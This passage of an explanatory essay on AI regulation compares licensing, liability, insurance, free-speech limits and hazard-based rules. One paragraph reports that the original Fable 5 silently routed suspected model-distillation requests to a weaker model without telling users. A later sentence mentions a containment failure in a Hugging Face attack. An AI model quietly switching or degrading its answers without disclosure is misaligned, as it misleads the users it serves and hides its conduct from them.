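Events in the summer of 2026 partly supported him. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* pointed out that the White House intervened over Mythos with no specific legal authority and no fixed threshold. But a licensing law with clear grounds, deadlines and appeals would have given officials less discretion than they had then.

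Companies also gain power when they restrict access. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes a safeguard in the original Fable 5 that detected attempts to use the model's answers to train other models. Fable then passed the request to a weaker model without telling the user. Researchers accused Anthropic of misleading users and hampering open-source work. The company apologized and made the switch visible. A company that cites safety as its reason for withholding a model can also be protecting its business, and outsiders may not be able to tell which reason mattered more.

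Expensive rules favor large companies, which can afford them more easily. In biotechnology, few university laboratories can pay to get an engineered crop approved. In the Verasight poll, 43% of American respondents thought the AI industry's own proposals for regulation were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public.

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers, as California largely does, and by funding tests publicly. Ali, in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, suggests addressing market power directly with the kind of rules governments once imposed on railroads, such as requiring cloud companies to serve all customers on equal terms. Ball would have several independent organizations check companies' safety claims, which would spread out the power to judge them. But companies could then choose the most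 lenient checker, unless someone else assigned one.

### Free speech

Unlike crop law, an American law requiring approval before an AI model's release might violate the First Amendment if the model's weights or answers count as speech. The amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop people from publishing something, and courts are especially hostile to rules that require permission first.

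There is some precedent for treating code as protected speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that the government had violated a mathematician's free speech rights by requiring a license to export encryption code, though the court later withdrew the decision so that it could rehear the case. Other courts have protected code as speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does when a computer runs it. That distinction favors a bar for AI, since people publish model weights mainly for computers to run rather than for people to read.

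Courts have said less about a model's answers. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

The closest court case involving dangerous technical knowledge is from 1979, when a judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after others printed similar information. The case suggests that a court may tolerate a restriction when the possible harm is enormous, but that the restriction becomes pointless once the information is available elsewhere.

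Whether an AI law would be constitutional in the United States would depend heavily on what it required. A requirement like China's to test a model's political answers would almost certainly be unconstitutional. A requirement to secure the weights and test whether the model helps people make pathogens has a much better chance of being upheld, particularly for a hosted service. A ban on publishing weights would be the hardest to defend. This is a problem for American lawmakers because nobody can take back weights once they are published.

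### Liability and insurance instead of approval

Someone who accepts all these objections might still want companies to pay for the harm they cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to be careful, and it can act on information about its model that no one else has.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan favors negligence law, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, over rules that make it pay for all harm regardless of care. He argues that negligence law is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses and takes better account of benefits to people other than the company's customers. He would also let victims reach a jury without further evidence of exactly what the developer did wrong if a model did something that would be a crime for a person.

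Even so, Ramakrishnan thinks liability alone would be inadequate and in some ways perverse. A company that investigates a danger creates records that victims can later use against it in court, so the threat of lawsuits can discourage it from investigating. This is especially harmful in AI, where society depends on developers to discover the risks. He therefore wants government bodies or neutral experts to make sure developers investigate before harm occurs.

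The other problem is that a catastrophe can cause more damage than any company could pay for. Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic may sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion. Suppose a company of that size releases a model that enables a pandemic killing 20 million people. Even at a very low value of $1 million per life, the damage is $20 trillion, ten times what the company is worth. If the chance of this is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm to the public is $20 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most $2 billion. Their financial incentive to spend on safety is therefore only about a tenth of what it should be.

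Insurance can partly help with this. An insurer might charge more for a model with weak safeguards, or refuse to cover a company that doesn't monitor its agents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurance has the most potential for catastrophic accidents, where companies' own incentives are most distorted. But insurers respond to what courts can make their customers pay, so insurance also works poorly when harm affects many people slightly, appears years later or has no clear cause.

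Liability and insurance are particularly difficult for harm involving biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* describes a hypothetical project in which one company supplies the AI, another makes the biological material and a third runs the experiment. If an infection spreads abroad, it is unclear which of them should pay and which country's courts should decide. A pandemic also produces claims everywhere at once, so an insurer can't cover them with premiums from customers who were unaffected.

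*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models two companies and calculates the liability needed to stop them from racing. Each would have to expect to pay twice its own share of the cost of a disaster. Courts could not collect that much from a bankrupt company, or anything from anyone after human extinction.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around the limit: punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. OpenAI, for example, might owe far more for the Hugging Face attack than the damage it did, because the same failure of containment could have caused a disaster. A company can pay damages for a near miss, so the threat is credible. But the court would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened, and the same estimate makes prior approval difficult.

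American nuclear power shows how approval and liability can work together. Reactor operators must get a license before they start, carry insurance, and contribute to a shared fund of roughly $16 billion if there is a serious accident. Federal law limits what they owe beyond that. For AI, liability is a reasonable substitute for approval when the company can afford to pay for the harm and victims can trace it, as with a break-in or a contaminated rice harvest. When the harm could be a pandemic, liability is a useful addition to approval but a poor replacement for it.

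### One rule for every technology

A third position is that governments should regulate all technologies by the same principle, rather than set a higher or lower bar for AI as a whole. The bar would rise with the harm a release could do, and rise further if nobody could reverse it. The US government has claimed to regulate biotechnology in a similar way since 1986. Under this principle, some AI models would face a lower bar than a new maize variety, and others a much higher one.

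Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that the right policy depends on the ratio of the expected loss from wrongly allowing a product to the expected loss from wrongly blocking it. If the first loss is much larger, the regulator should block the product. If the second is much larger, the regulator should allow it. In between, the regulator should allow limited use and monitor the results.

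The principle is fair, and it would rule out some poor arguments, such as demanding a strict review just because a product contains AI, or resisting one just because software has never needed it. But people can agree on the principle and still disagree about almost every case. Fouchier and his critics all accepted that a laboratory's risk mattered, but their estimates differed by a factor of millions. Kaivanto thinks AI is harder still, because with a general-purpose model nobody can credibly work out how bad each mistake would be.

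Reversibility has more than one meaning. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, notes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can go back in time. A three-month delay, for example, permanently deprives somebody of three months of a better medicine. He takes a more useful meaning from economics, in which an action is irreversible if it limits what people can do later. A precaution is then valuable if it keeps choices open while people learn more. By that standard, delaying the release of model weights is far more reversible than publishing them, because a company that waits can still publish.

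The hazard-based rule mostly moves the dispute to measurement, but that is still progress because some of the measurements are possible. Testers can retrain an open model to make it as dangerous as they can, and researchers can run larger laboratory trials with biology graduates. It is even easier to establish whether a company can withdraw a model, and doing so requires no forecast.

The rule doesn't cover cases where the measurements are inconclusive, as they often will be for a new model. Taleb and colleagues would withhold the model until its developer proved with near certainty that it was safe. Narayanan and Kapoor would be reluctant to restrict it for harm that nobody had demonstrated. Both could sincerely claim to be following the rule, so a government that adopts it must still decide who has the burden of proof.
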